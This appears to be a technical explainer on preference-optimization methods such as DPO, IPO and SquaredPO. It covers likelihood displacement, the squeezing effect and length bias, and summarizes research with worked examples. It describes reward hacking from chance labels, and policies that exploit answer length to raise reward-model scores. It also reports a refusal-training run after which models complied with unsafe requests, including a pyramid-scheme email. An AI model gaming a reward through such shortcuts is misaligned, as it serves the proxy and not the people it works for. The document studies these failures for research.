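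The policies (0.6, 0.06, 0.34) and (0.01, 0.001, 0.989) still have equal losses even if y₁ is preferred to y₂ in every comparison, because y₁ is ten times as likely as y₂ in both. Contradictory labels make the best margin finite. Without them, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

This argument shows what the loss permits, not what training will do. If a model stores a separate adjustable score for each of the three answers and starts at the reference, the contradictory labels push equally in opposite directions, so the gradient is zero and the model never changes. In a neural network, however, answers share weights, so an update meant for one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

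The same researchers built a small decision tree to see where probability goes in a network. Each path takes three steps with three choices at each, giving 27 paths. A path represents an answer, and each choice represents a token. They first trained a small recurrent network to reproduce three example paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with β at 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

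All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the preference pair, often concentrating it on a few of them. The preferred path frequently lost probability along with the rejected one. DPO's results were noisy. In one run the preferred path kept much of its probability, and three further runs at the same β also gave noisy results. This variation would be expected if the loss only partly determines the outcome. But the researchers deliberately exaggerated the shortage of data, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline in the Pythia summaries came from this mechanism.

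### Chance results in rare comparisons

Answers that do appear in the data can cause trouble too. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study answers that raters compared only rarely, so that one unlucky label can mislead the model. They distinguish two types of reward hacking:

- **Type I:** a poor answer wins a rare comparison by chance, and training makes it more likely.
- **Type II:** a good answer loses a rare comparison by chance, and training makes it less likely.

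They use problems with three answers to prove that both can happen. The model gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

For Type I, suppose two answers are good (true reward 1) and one is bad (true reward 0). The reference model is already the best one available, and it gives each good answer a probability of 42% and the bad answer 16%. On average, only one comparison in the dataset includes the bad answer, and the rest are between the two good ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bad answer has a 27% chance of beating a good one. The chance that it appears exactly once and wins is at least 10%, however large the dataset.

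When that happens, the DPO loss on this pair falls as the bad answer's score rises, whatever the value of β. The score climbs to its limit of 1, and all three answers end up at 33%. The average true reward drops from 0.84 to 0.67.

The final model is still very close to the reference, with a KL divergence of only about 0.10. In another version of the problem, the reference model gives all three answers equal probability and only one is good. The damaged model ends up at a KL of 0.08, while the best available model is at 0.12, so tightening a limit on drift would exclude the best model before the damaged one. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore conclude that staying close to the initial model does not prevent Type I hacking. Their proposition covers DPO, IPO and two other variants of DPO, one of which penalizes drift more strongly.

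For Type II, suppose only the third answer is good, and the reference model gives it a probability of 58%. If that answer loses its only comparison, DPO lowers its probability to 33%. Adding an SFT term does not help, because the good answer is labeled as rejected and the SFT term raises the probability of the answer that beat it.

These are existence proofs for deliberately simple cases, so the 10% is not an estimate of how often real training goes wrong. The idea of a rarely compared answer also needs adjusting for language models, where almost every answer occurs only once. The closest equivalent is probably a rare kind of answer, such as a format that appears in a few pairs and happens to win most of them.

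Their remedy changes the labels during training. For rarely compared pairs, the label moves towards the model's current preference until the pair has almost no effect. They combine this with a new loss called POWER. On Llama-3-8B trained with about 7,000 pairs, the full method had a length-adjusted win rate of 31.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.5% for DPO. POWER without the changing labels reached 29.6%, so most of the gain came from the new loss. Because that loss also divides log-probabilities by answer length and includes an SFT term, the result doesn't show how much of DPO's shortfall was due to chance labels.

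### IPO and the fading penalty

In the Type I example, changing β did not change where DPO ended up. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is a general weakness. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer y₁ to y₂. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for y₁ is then higher than the reward for y₂ by log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 1, the best policy makes the ratio of y₁'s probability to y₂'s four times what it was under the reference policy.

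But if the dataset holds just one label for this pair, the recorded preference is 100%. Even with three raters, all three would choose y₁ about half the time, which also gives a recorded preference of 100%. To fit that preference, the Bradley–Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives y₂ a probability of zero, however large β is. DPO derives from an objective with a KL penalty, but the penalty can't outweigh an infinite difference in reward.

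Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that over-optimization is less severe in practice with a reward model because reward models underfit. Developers regularize them, which keeps their scores finite and indirectly keeps the policy near the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

IPO gives the margin a finite target instead. Let Δ be the margin before multiplication by β. The original IPO loss for a pair is proportional to

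(Δ − 1/(2β))².

IPO's original target for Δ is 1/(2β), where the paper writes τ for β. The version in the Pythia experiments doubles the target to 1/β. With β = 0.1, the original target is 5. In the earlier worked example, Δ had reached 23 and DPO was still increasing it, whereas IPO with the original target would reduce it to 5.

When the reference policy gives each of two answers 50% and raters always prefer y₁, DPO's optimum gives y₁ 100% at any β, while IPO's gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test language models, but they trained policies over three answers, using one comparison for each pair of answers. DPO always converged on the top answer, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large.

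The bound also limits the damage in the Type II example. With IPO, the probability of the good answer falls from 58% to 45% at β = 1, and only to 55% at β = 5. With DPO, it falls to 33% at every β.

On language models the results are mixed. In the Pythia experiments, IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same β and was less prone to over-optimization, but it didn't rescue the 1-billion-parameter model. Rashidinejad and Tian compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B using two public sets of prompts and length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates:

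| Data | Starting model | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Base model after SFT | 18.5% | 20.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9% | 43.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Base model after SFT | 22.5% | 10.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.2% | 36.6% |

IPO did slightly better on HelpSteer2 and much worse on UltraFeedback. A low final score can mean that a model was over-optimized or that it didn't learn enough. IPO's target may have kept the UltraFeedback models from making useful changes, but only win rates from several points in training could show whether it did.

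IPO also does not solve the problem of unseen answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss fixes the ratio of two answers' probabilities but not the probability of either answer. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that IPO has infinitely many solutions if the data leave out an answer the model could give.

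Nguyen and colleagues trace this weakness to where the loss measures drift. For small margins, the DPO loss is approximately

0.693 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8.

The middle term widens the margin, and the last term, Δ², limits this widening much as a KL penalty would. If both answers in each pair were sampled from the current model, the gradient of the Δ² term would on average match that of the KL divergence, up to a constant factor. But the pairs in a fixed dataset come from an earlier model. As training moves the model away from that earlier one, the Δ² term constrains only the answers in the dataset, not the answers the model now generates. IPO's loss has the same limitation because it applies its squared term to the same dataset answers.

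They checked this in a problem with four possible answers. At large β, the gradient of the Δ² term pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. At small β, which lets the policy move further, the two could point in opposing directions. A small β thus both weakens the penalty and makes it less accurate.

The correction, IS-DPO, weights each pair by how likely the current model is to write its two answers, relative to the reference model. In the earlier worked example, the log-probabilities fell by 5 and 28, so the weight would be e⁻³³, or practically zero. Pairs that no longer resemble the model's own writing therefore have almost no effect on training, which slows to a halt without anyone choosing when to stop. At β = 0.01, IS-DPO avoided the decline and kept the KL much lower than the other methods did. On the Helpful and Harmless data, GPT-4 preferred its answers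 to the dataset's chosen ones 74% of the time, compared with 71% for DPO. Much of the benefit seems to come from stopping early, which a developer could also achieve by evaluating saved checkpoints.

### When DPO matches reward-model training

DPO is derived to have the same optimum as training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optima match whenever some set of finite rewards fits the preference data best, even if the raters do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. This condition can fail when labels are unanimous, because the best-fitting rewards are then infinite. The two methods can also produce different results in practice, since a reward model and a language model trained on the same pairs may generalize differently to unseen answers.

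The 2026 analysis by Yang and colleagues proposes a condition on the reference model instead. Let δ_ref be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one under the reference. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if, for every pair,

δ_ref > −(reward difference)/β.

RLHF has the same optimum, so the condition shows only whether that optimum ranks the two answers correctly. A larger β makes the condition harder to meet, so a setting that looks more cautious is also more likely to leave the ranking wrong. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the preferred answer's initial log-probability must be less than 2 below the rejected answer's.

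The analysis is more useful for describing how DPO can appear to succeed. Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that favour the preferred answer more than the reference model does but still assign the rejected answer a higher probability. Such a policy has a positive preference margin and a lower loss than the reference. As β grows very large, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, δ_ref − δ), where δ is the same log-probability gap in the trained model, so this scaled loss reaches zero once δ reaches δ_ref.

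Yang and colleagues also argue that models can get stuck in this space because the gradient weakens as the margin grows. How much it weakens depends on β. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability starts 15 below the rejected one's. By the time the two are equally likely, the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18 at β = 0.1, which is still enough for useful training. At β = 0.5, it has dropped to 0.0006, and training on that pair has nearly stopped.

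IPO can leave pairs in the wrong order as well. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a pair can reach zero IPO loss while the rejected answer remains more likely. At β = 0.1, IPO aims to raise the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 relative to the rejected one's, so a preferred answer that starts 15 below the rejected one finishes 10 below.

To correct the ranking, Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, which requires a larger margin from each pair. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 28.9% when trained with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted figures were 26.6% and 25.1%. The extra margin is proportional to 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x). For answers with log-probabilities of −40 and −42, that sum is about 2 × 10¹⁸,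 and it varies enormously with answer length. A working version must therefore rescale the probabilities or use an extremely small multiplier. The benchmark gains may depend on how this is done as much as on the theory.

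## How preferred answers lose probability during training

In the worked example with starting log-probabilities of −40 and −42, the preferred answer became less likely while the DPO loss improved. This likelihood displacement often lowers the average log-probability of preferred answers across a whole dataset. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same drop on test prompts, so the effect is not limited to the training pairs.

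Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the displacement benign if the answers that gain the lost probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they say the same thing in different words. They call it catastrophic if those answers are much worse. The risk depends on how many good answers the task has. A request for a poem has many, so the lost probability can easily move to another good answer. Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is catastrophic for a maths problem, which has few correct answers.

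### Training on one prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in a very simple setting, where each prompt asks whether a given statement is something the model would say and each answer is a single token. After one pass of SFT over 1,000 such prompts, they trained the model with DPO on one prompt for 100 steps, with β = 0.1. They did this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens and kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

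| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

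When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the preferred token went to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. This was clearest in OLMo-1B's second pair, where both tokens were negative, yet the probability of "Yes" rose while that of "No" fell almost to zero.

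Each of these figures is the largest fall between any two steps of a run, and the worst point was often temporary. In OLMo-1B's second pair, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5. By step 25 the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a leading space, and at step 100 variants of "no" still held most of the probability. In Gemma-2B's second pair, the preferred "No" ended 0.84 higher than it began. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can push probability to the opposite answer, but here the effect was temporary. The model may not recover in ordinary training, where it usually sees each prompt only a few times and never trains on one for 100 consecutive steps.

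Removing the SFT stage made the probability of OLMo-1B's "No" much more stable (it fell from 0.98 to 0.85), and none of the tokens that gained the most probability had the opposite meaning. In Gemma-2B, however, "Yes" still gained probability as "No" lost it. When IPO replaced DPO, OLMo-1B's "No" again fell to 0.01 while "Yes" and "Sure" rose.

### Why the opposite token can rise

Preferred answers can lose probability during training because of how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. Each token z in the vocabulary has a vector W_z, called its unembedding. The token's raw score, or logit, is the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A softmax exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities that add to one.

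To raise the preferred token relative to the rejected one, training moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This movement changes the logits of all the other tokens as well. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single prompt with one-token answers, the preferred token's log-probability changes at the rate

d/dt log π(y₊) = c · [ m − (1 − π₊ + π₋) · ⟨W₊, W₋⟩ − Σ π(z) · ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩ ].

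Here π₊ and π₋ are the current probabilities of the two tokens, and the sum runs over all other tokens z. The factor c is positive and comes from the slope of the loss. The term m is never negative and collects everything that raises the preferred token. Two things can outweigh it:

- The vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens point in similar directions, which makes ⟨W₊, W₋⟩ large.
- Some other token that is already likely has a vector that points along W₊ − W₋.

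The second condition also determines which tokens gain. For any other token z, log π(z) changes at a rate of c · ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩ plus an amount that is the same for all such tokens.

An invented example shows how "Yes" can end up more probable than "No" even when "No" is the preferred token. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Never", each with a two-dimensional vector. The first number measures how affirmative the token is, and the second measures a feature that "Yes" and "No" share but "Never" lacks. The hidden state is (−0.4, 1.5).

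| Token | Vector | Probability | Inner product with W₊ − W₋ | Rate of change of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 2) | 0.828 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never (rejected) | (−4, −2) | 0.005 | −16 | −25.6 |
| Yes | (2, 2) | 0.167 | 12 | +4.8 |

The difference W₊ − W₋ is (2, 4). Its first number is positive because the first number for "Never" is more negative than the one for "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards "Yes". The last column, which leaves out the factor c, also includes the change to the token vectors. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens quickly, so the loss falls, but "No" loses probability and "Yes" gains it.

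Token vectors in real models meet this condition. Razin and colleagues split W₊ − W₋, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, into a part parallel to the preferred token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger for all six pairs they tested. With "No" preferred over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the parallel part had length 0.16 and the perpendicular part 3.14, so almost none of the push was in the direction of "No".

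### Longer answers and the CHES score

With answers of many tokens, the hidden states also matter. The network produces one at every position, and an update at one position affects another according to how similar their hidden states are. The exact formula weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in real models, so they set them all to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

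CHES(y₊, y₋) = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²,

where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected answers. A high score means that the rejected answer resembles the preferred one, as the model represents them, and predicts more displacement. Computing it takes a single run of the model over the dataset, with no training.

To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, by score. They picked groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. For all three models, the preferred answers' log-probability fell more when the group's scores were higher. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the answers and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict displacement.

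The score depends partly on the lengths of the two answers. For Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states in UltraFeedback were positive, so each extra token in the rejected answer tends to raise the score. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a preferred answer of T₊ tokens paired with a rejected one of T₋ tokens would score T₊T₋ − T₊². A preferred answer of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would then score 5,000, and swapping the two would give −7,500. One of the top-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B was a maths problem with a 210-token preferred answer and a 425-token rejected one. One of the lowest-scoring pairs consisted of a 508-token recipe and a 16-token reply that contained no recipe. Length alone could therefore account for some of the score's predictive power, but the comparison did not include it as a measure. For filtering data, Razin and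 colleagues divide the sums by the answers' lengths.

The theory behind the score also simplifies training by treating every hidden state as freely adjustable, leaving out the network that produces it, and describing only a single instant. It gives no general rule for which long answers gain the lost probability.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. They trained the models on about 370 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals. When both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

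| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The fall was similar on test prompts. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused twice to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after DPO.

Because the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Two such refusals differ in wording but barely in meaning, like "No" and "Never", so the update does little to separate refusing from complying. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers that of the other, and the lost probability can shift to compliance. Averaged over the training set, the log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 59 in Gemma-2B-IT and 48 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

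When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, both kinds of pair lowered the refusal rate. The result for non-refusals is less surprising, since the preferred answer in those pairs complies with the request.

The training settings were aggressive. The researchers chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began, and at their batch size a pass over 370 prompts takes only about a dozen updates. Less aggressive settings would probably have done less damage. Razin and colleagues do not claim that this damage occurs in every project, and they note that DPO often improves general instruction following. But a developer who wants a small chat model to refuse more reliably might well use the same method, sampling pairs from the model and letting a judge rank them.

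### The squeezing effect

A second account of displacement starts from the softmax. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how one update on a training example changes the model's predictions elsewhere. To a first approximation, the change in the log-probabilities is

Δ log π(observed example) ≈ −η · A · K · G,

where η is the learning rate. G measures the error on the training example and sets the direction and force of the update. K measures how similar the two examples are to the network, and so how much of the force carries over. A depends on the model's current probabilities and accounts for the fact that they must add to one.

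SFT raises the probability of chosen tokens, and DPO also lowers the probability of rejected ones. When DPO lowers the probability of a token that is already unlikely, almost every other token loses probability too, and the most likely token gains it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

After the two answers diverge, only the push-down acts on positions in the rejected answer. At one such position, the model might give four possible next tokens, A, B, C and D, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, where the rejected answer contains D. A gradient descent step of size 1 on log p_D, taken on the logits, subtracts 1 − p_D from the logit of D and adds p_k to the logit of every other token k. The final column shows the result if the rejected answer contains A instead.

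| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.253 | 0.442 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

The rejected token, D, already had a probability near zero, so most of A's gain of 0.083 came from B and C, which were not in the training pair. A's logit rose by 0.60, so its exponential grew by a factor of 1.82, compared with 1.35 for B. The sum of the four exponentials grew by a factor of 1.60, so A's probability rose while B's fell. Two more steps of the same kind would raise A to about 0.86 and lower C to 0.02. When the rejected token is the likely one instead, all the other tokens gain probability.

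Because of this contrast, Ren and Sutherland expect on-policy data to work better. Answers sampled from the model tend to have high probability under it, whereas a rejected answer from another model or a person may contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced squeezing in a softmax classifier with no text and no deep network, so the effect does not depend on anything specific to language models. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) attributes squeezing to badly applied gradient ascent and extends the analysis of probability-lowering updates to GRPO.

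Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. During DPO, they tracked the probability of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts, including unrelated sentences and rewordings of the preferred and rejected answers.

The rejected answers lost probability fastest, their rewordings somewhat more slowly, and rewordings of the preferred answers more slowly still. Almost every tracked response became less likely. The exception was the string made by taking the model's most likely token at each position. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The preferred answers had gained less during SFT, rising from −130 to −90.

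The researchers built that string by feeding in the preferred answer's own earlier words at each position and recording the top token that followed, so it is not quite an answer the model would write. The rise shows that the model's predictions along the preferred answer became much more concentrated, as expected from squeezing, but it does not directly show what the model generates. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long preference training.

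### Where the two accounts conflict

The worked position above contains no preferred token. At a position where both answers share the same context, such as the first token, the two pushes combine and the squeezing terms cancel. Let p be the vector of current probabilities, and let e₊ and e₋ be vectors with a 1 at the preferred and rejected tokens and 0 elsewhere. The combined push on the logits is

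(e₊ − p) − (e₋ − p) = e₊ − e₋.

Only the logits of the preferred and rejected tokens move. If B is preferred and D rejected, one step of size 1 changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D to 0.398, 0.540, 0.060 and 0.002, so the preferred token gains probability. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the preferred token can never lose probability if answers are one token long and the hidden state stays fixed. They conclude that squeezing cannot fully explain why preferred answers lose probability, and that changes in the hidden states are essential.

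The proof does not rule out a role for squeezing in longer answers. Once the two answers diverge, their contexts differ, so each position receives only one of the two pushes. Squeezing at positions in the rejected answer can then spread to similar positions in the preferred answer through shared weights. The factor K in Ren and Sutherland's formula describes this spread, and the CHES score measures something close to it. Squeezing describes what a push-down does at a position, while the geometry of the embeddings determines which other positions and tokens the push-down affects. Ren and Sutherland say that the analysis becomes more complicated when it includes both pushes and the sequence of tokens.

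The two accounts, however, imply different choices of training data. The squeezing account implies that both answers should be sampled from the model. In the refusal experiment, both answers came from the model, and the result was catastrophic because they were too alike. Training on human-labelled pairs written by other models, each with one refusal and one non-refusal, made the preferred answers more likely. Sampling from the model avoids improbable rejected answers, but it does not ensure that the two answers differ in the relevant way, such as one refusing and the other not.

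Other researchers have proposed simpler causes, which Razin and colleagues tested or reviewed:

- **Small edit distance.** Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that pairs differing by only a few tokens can cause displacement. The reason is easy to see in a sum that is right in one answer and wrong by one digit in the other. The text after that digit may be identical, so training pushes the same words up in one context and down in a nearly identical one. In UltraFeedback, though, where most pairs differ in many places, edit distance did not predict which preferred answers would fall.
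- **Limited capacity.** Tajwar and colleagues suggested that a model may be too small to separate the answers, or that many training examples may interfere with one another. Displacement in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt shows that neither condition is necessary.
- **The SFT stage.** A 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues linked the fall to SFT on the preferred answers before DPO. Displacement also occurred in models that skipped this stage.

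The one-prompt experiment shows that displacement can occur without these causes, but they could still make it worse. Razin and colleagues' theory confirms that adding training examples can worsen it. A preferred token can lose probability because another prompt's pair rejects it. It can also lose probability when the other pair contains different tokens, because training raises the probability of that pair's preferred token on this prompt as well. Limited capacity could worsen displacement too. The experiment used three models of 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters from different families, so it does not show whether displacement is worse in a 100-million-parameter model.

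### When a falling probability does no harm

The probability of preferred answers can fall somewhat even when training succeeds, because log-probability is measured on one exact string and a model can move from one good wording to another without getting worse.

Training answers can also be expected to lose log-probability on average, for a mathematical reason that *MaPPO* (2025) traces to Rafailov and colleagues. The average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over answers sampled from the reference model is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If the training answers are typical of what the reference model writes, any change to the model therefore lowers their log-probability on average. This average includes rejected answers, so preferred answers can still become more likely. For example, if the reference model gives two answers 50% each and training moves the preferred one to 80% and the rejected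 one to 20%, the average log-ratio is −0.22, but the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 0.47.

Researchers can distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement by reading or scoring the model's new answers, but not from the size of the fall in log-probability. The best evidence comes from the refusal experiment, in which Razin and colleagues also trained the two models on only the pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The log-probability of the preferred refusals still fell, by 46 in Gemma-2B-IT and 28 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but both models refused more unsafe requests than before. The probability must have gone largely to other refusals. The drop of 46 was not much smaller than the drop of 59 that accompanied far fewer refusals.

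### SFT terms and DPO-Positive

The most direct remedy is to reward the preferred answer's own probability by adding an SFT term, −λ log π(y₊|x), to the preference loss, where λ sets the term's strength. Razin and colleagues show that this term always pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up, in proportion to λ and to the squared size of its gradient. If λ is small, the push may still be too weak to keep the probability from falling.

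DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, applies a similar correction only when it is needed. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred answer falls below its reference probability:

margin = β · [ Δ₊ − Δ₋ − λ · max(0, −Δ₊) ],

where Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since the start of training. In the −40/−42 example, Δ₊ is −5 and Δ₋ is −28. DPO counts this as a margin of 2.3. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive gives 0.1 × (−5 + 28 − 25) = −0.2, so the loss is higher than at the start and the apparent success becomes a failure. Any λ above 4.6 has this effect here. A smaller λ would still accept the trade, because a large enough fall in the rejected answer can pay for a fall in the preferred one.

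### Choosing more distinct pairs

Filtering by CHES score changes the data instead of the loss. The refusal experiment compared it with an SFT term and with the human-labelled pairs:

| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Drop prevented |
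| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Drop prevented |
| DPO on low-CHES pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

The SFT term kept the preferred answers probable, as intended, but filtering led to more refusals even though the preferred answers became less likely. Training on pairs that contrast refusing with complying is evidently more useful than keeping a particular refusal probable.

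For the main result, filtering kept only 5% of the pairs, or about 18 of 370. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but above that the refusal rate dropped again. At the stated batch size of 32, one pass through 18 pairs is a single update. Filtering may therefore have reduced some of the damage because the model trained less, although less training cannot explain why refusals rose. A developer with a few hundred pairs might do better to generate new ones with clearer contrasts than to discard most of the old ones. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering helps with general instruction following.

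As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland train on both the preferred and the rejected answers during SFT, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable when DPO pushes them down. This brings training closer to the last column of the squeezing table. Before DPO, their model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. By the sixth pass, these win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%. The method needs no new data and no change to the DPO loss, but it teaches the model answers that raters rejected, which seems unwise when those answers are unsafe or plainly wrong.

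### SquaredPO

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement, the loss of probability by preferred answers, to the KL penalty from which DPO derives. Let t be an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of t log t over the reference model's answers. Since t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, an answer adds least to the penalty when it has lost about 63% of its probability. This does no harm when the penalty covers all possible answers, because their ratios must average 1 and so cannot all be 0.37.

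A penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset gives the same DPO loss as one that covers all possible answers. Under the narrower penalty, the dataset answers can all lose probability to unseen answers. Pipano and colleagues prove that, at the optimum under this penalty, every dataset answer keeps at most 37% of its reference probability if some unseen answer has at least as high a reward. This condition usually holds because there are so many possible answers.

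SquaredPO is meant to keep preferred answers from losing probability during training. It replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, where t is an answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The new function is lowest at t = 1, where the answer's probability has not changed. The implicit reward in the loss changes from β log t to β(log t)/t, and dividing by t makes the reward change sharply once an answer has become less likely.

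As a result, SquaredPO stops training on a pair much sooner than DPO does. Suppose β = 0.01 and the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers have fallen by 3 and 6. DPO's margin is 0.03, so the pair still has nearly its full weight in the gradient. SquaredPO's margin is 0.01 × (6e⁶ − 3e³), or about 23.6, so the pair's weight is practically zero. SquaredPO therefore seems to limit displacement partly because it stops lowering the rejected answer's probability sooner.

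Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. They also tested χPO, an earlier variant of DPO with a stronger penalty on drift. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
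| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO, and the extreme falls disappeared. Of the preferred answers whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues also examined displacement in Qwen2-0.5B, which is closer in size to models that run on phones, but they measured win rates only for the 8-billion-parameter model.

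SquaredPO prevented the collapse, but the trained model was hardly better than the one it started from, with win rates of about 51%. DPO did at least as well after a single pass, even though it lowered the probability of the preferred answers more. The researchers used typical DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so tuning might improve its results. On this evidence, SquaredPO mainly protects developers who train for too long, and they could get the same protection by saving the DPO model after the first pass.

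## Length, style and other shortcuts in preference data

Length is the best-measured shortcut in preference data. A preference pair records which answer won but not why, so if helpful answers also tend to be longer, training rewards length along with helpfulness. Every pair with a longer winner pushes the model toward longer answers, whereas what makes an answer correct or useful differs from prompt to prompt. A simple feature that many pairs share can therefore dominate what the model learns, even if it is only correlated with quality.

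### Length bias in reward models

Early evidence came from reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models and policies from the 7-billion-parameter Llama on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, and Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote the preferred and rejected replies under different instructions.

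| Measurement | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward-model score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer, before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length and measured how much the score rose within each group. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so PPO's higher reward came almost entirely from longer answers.

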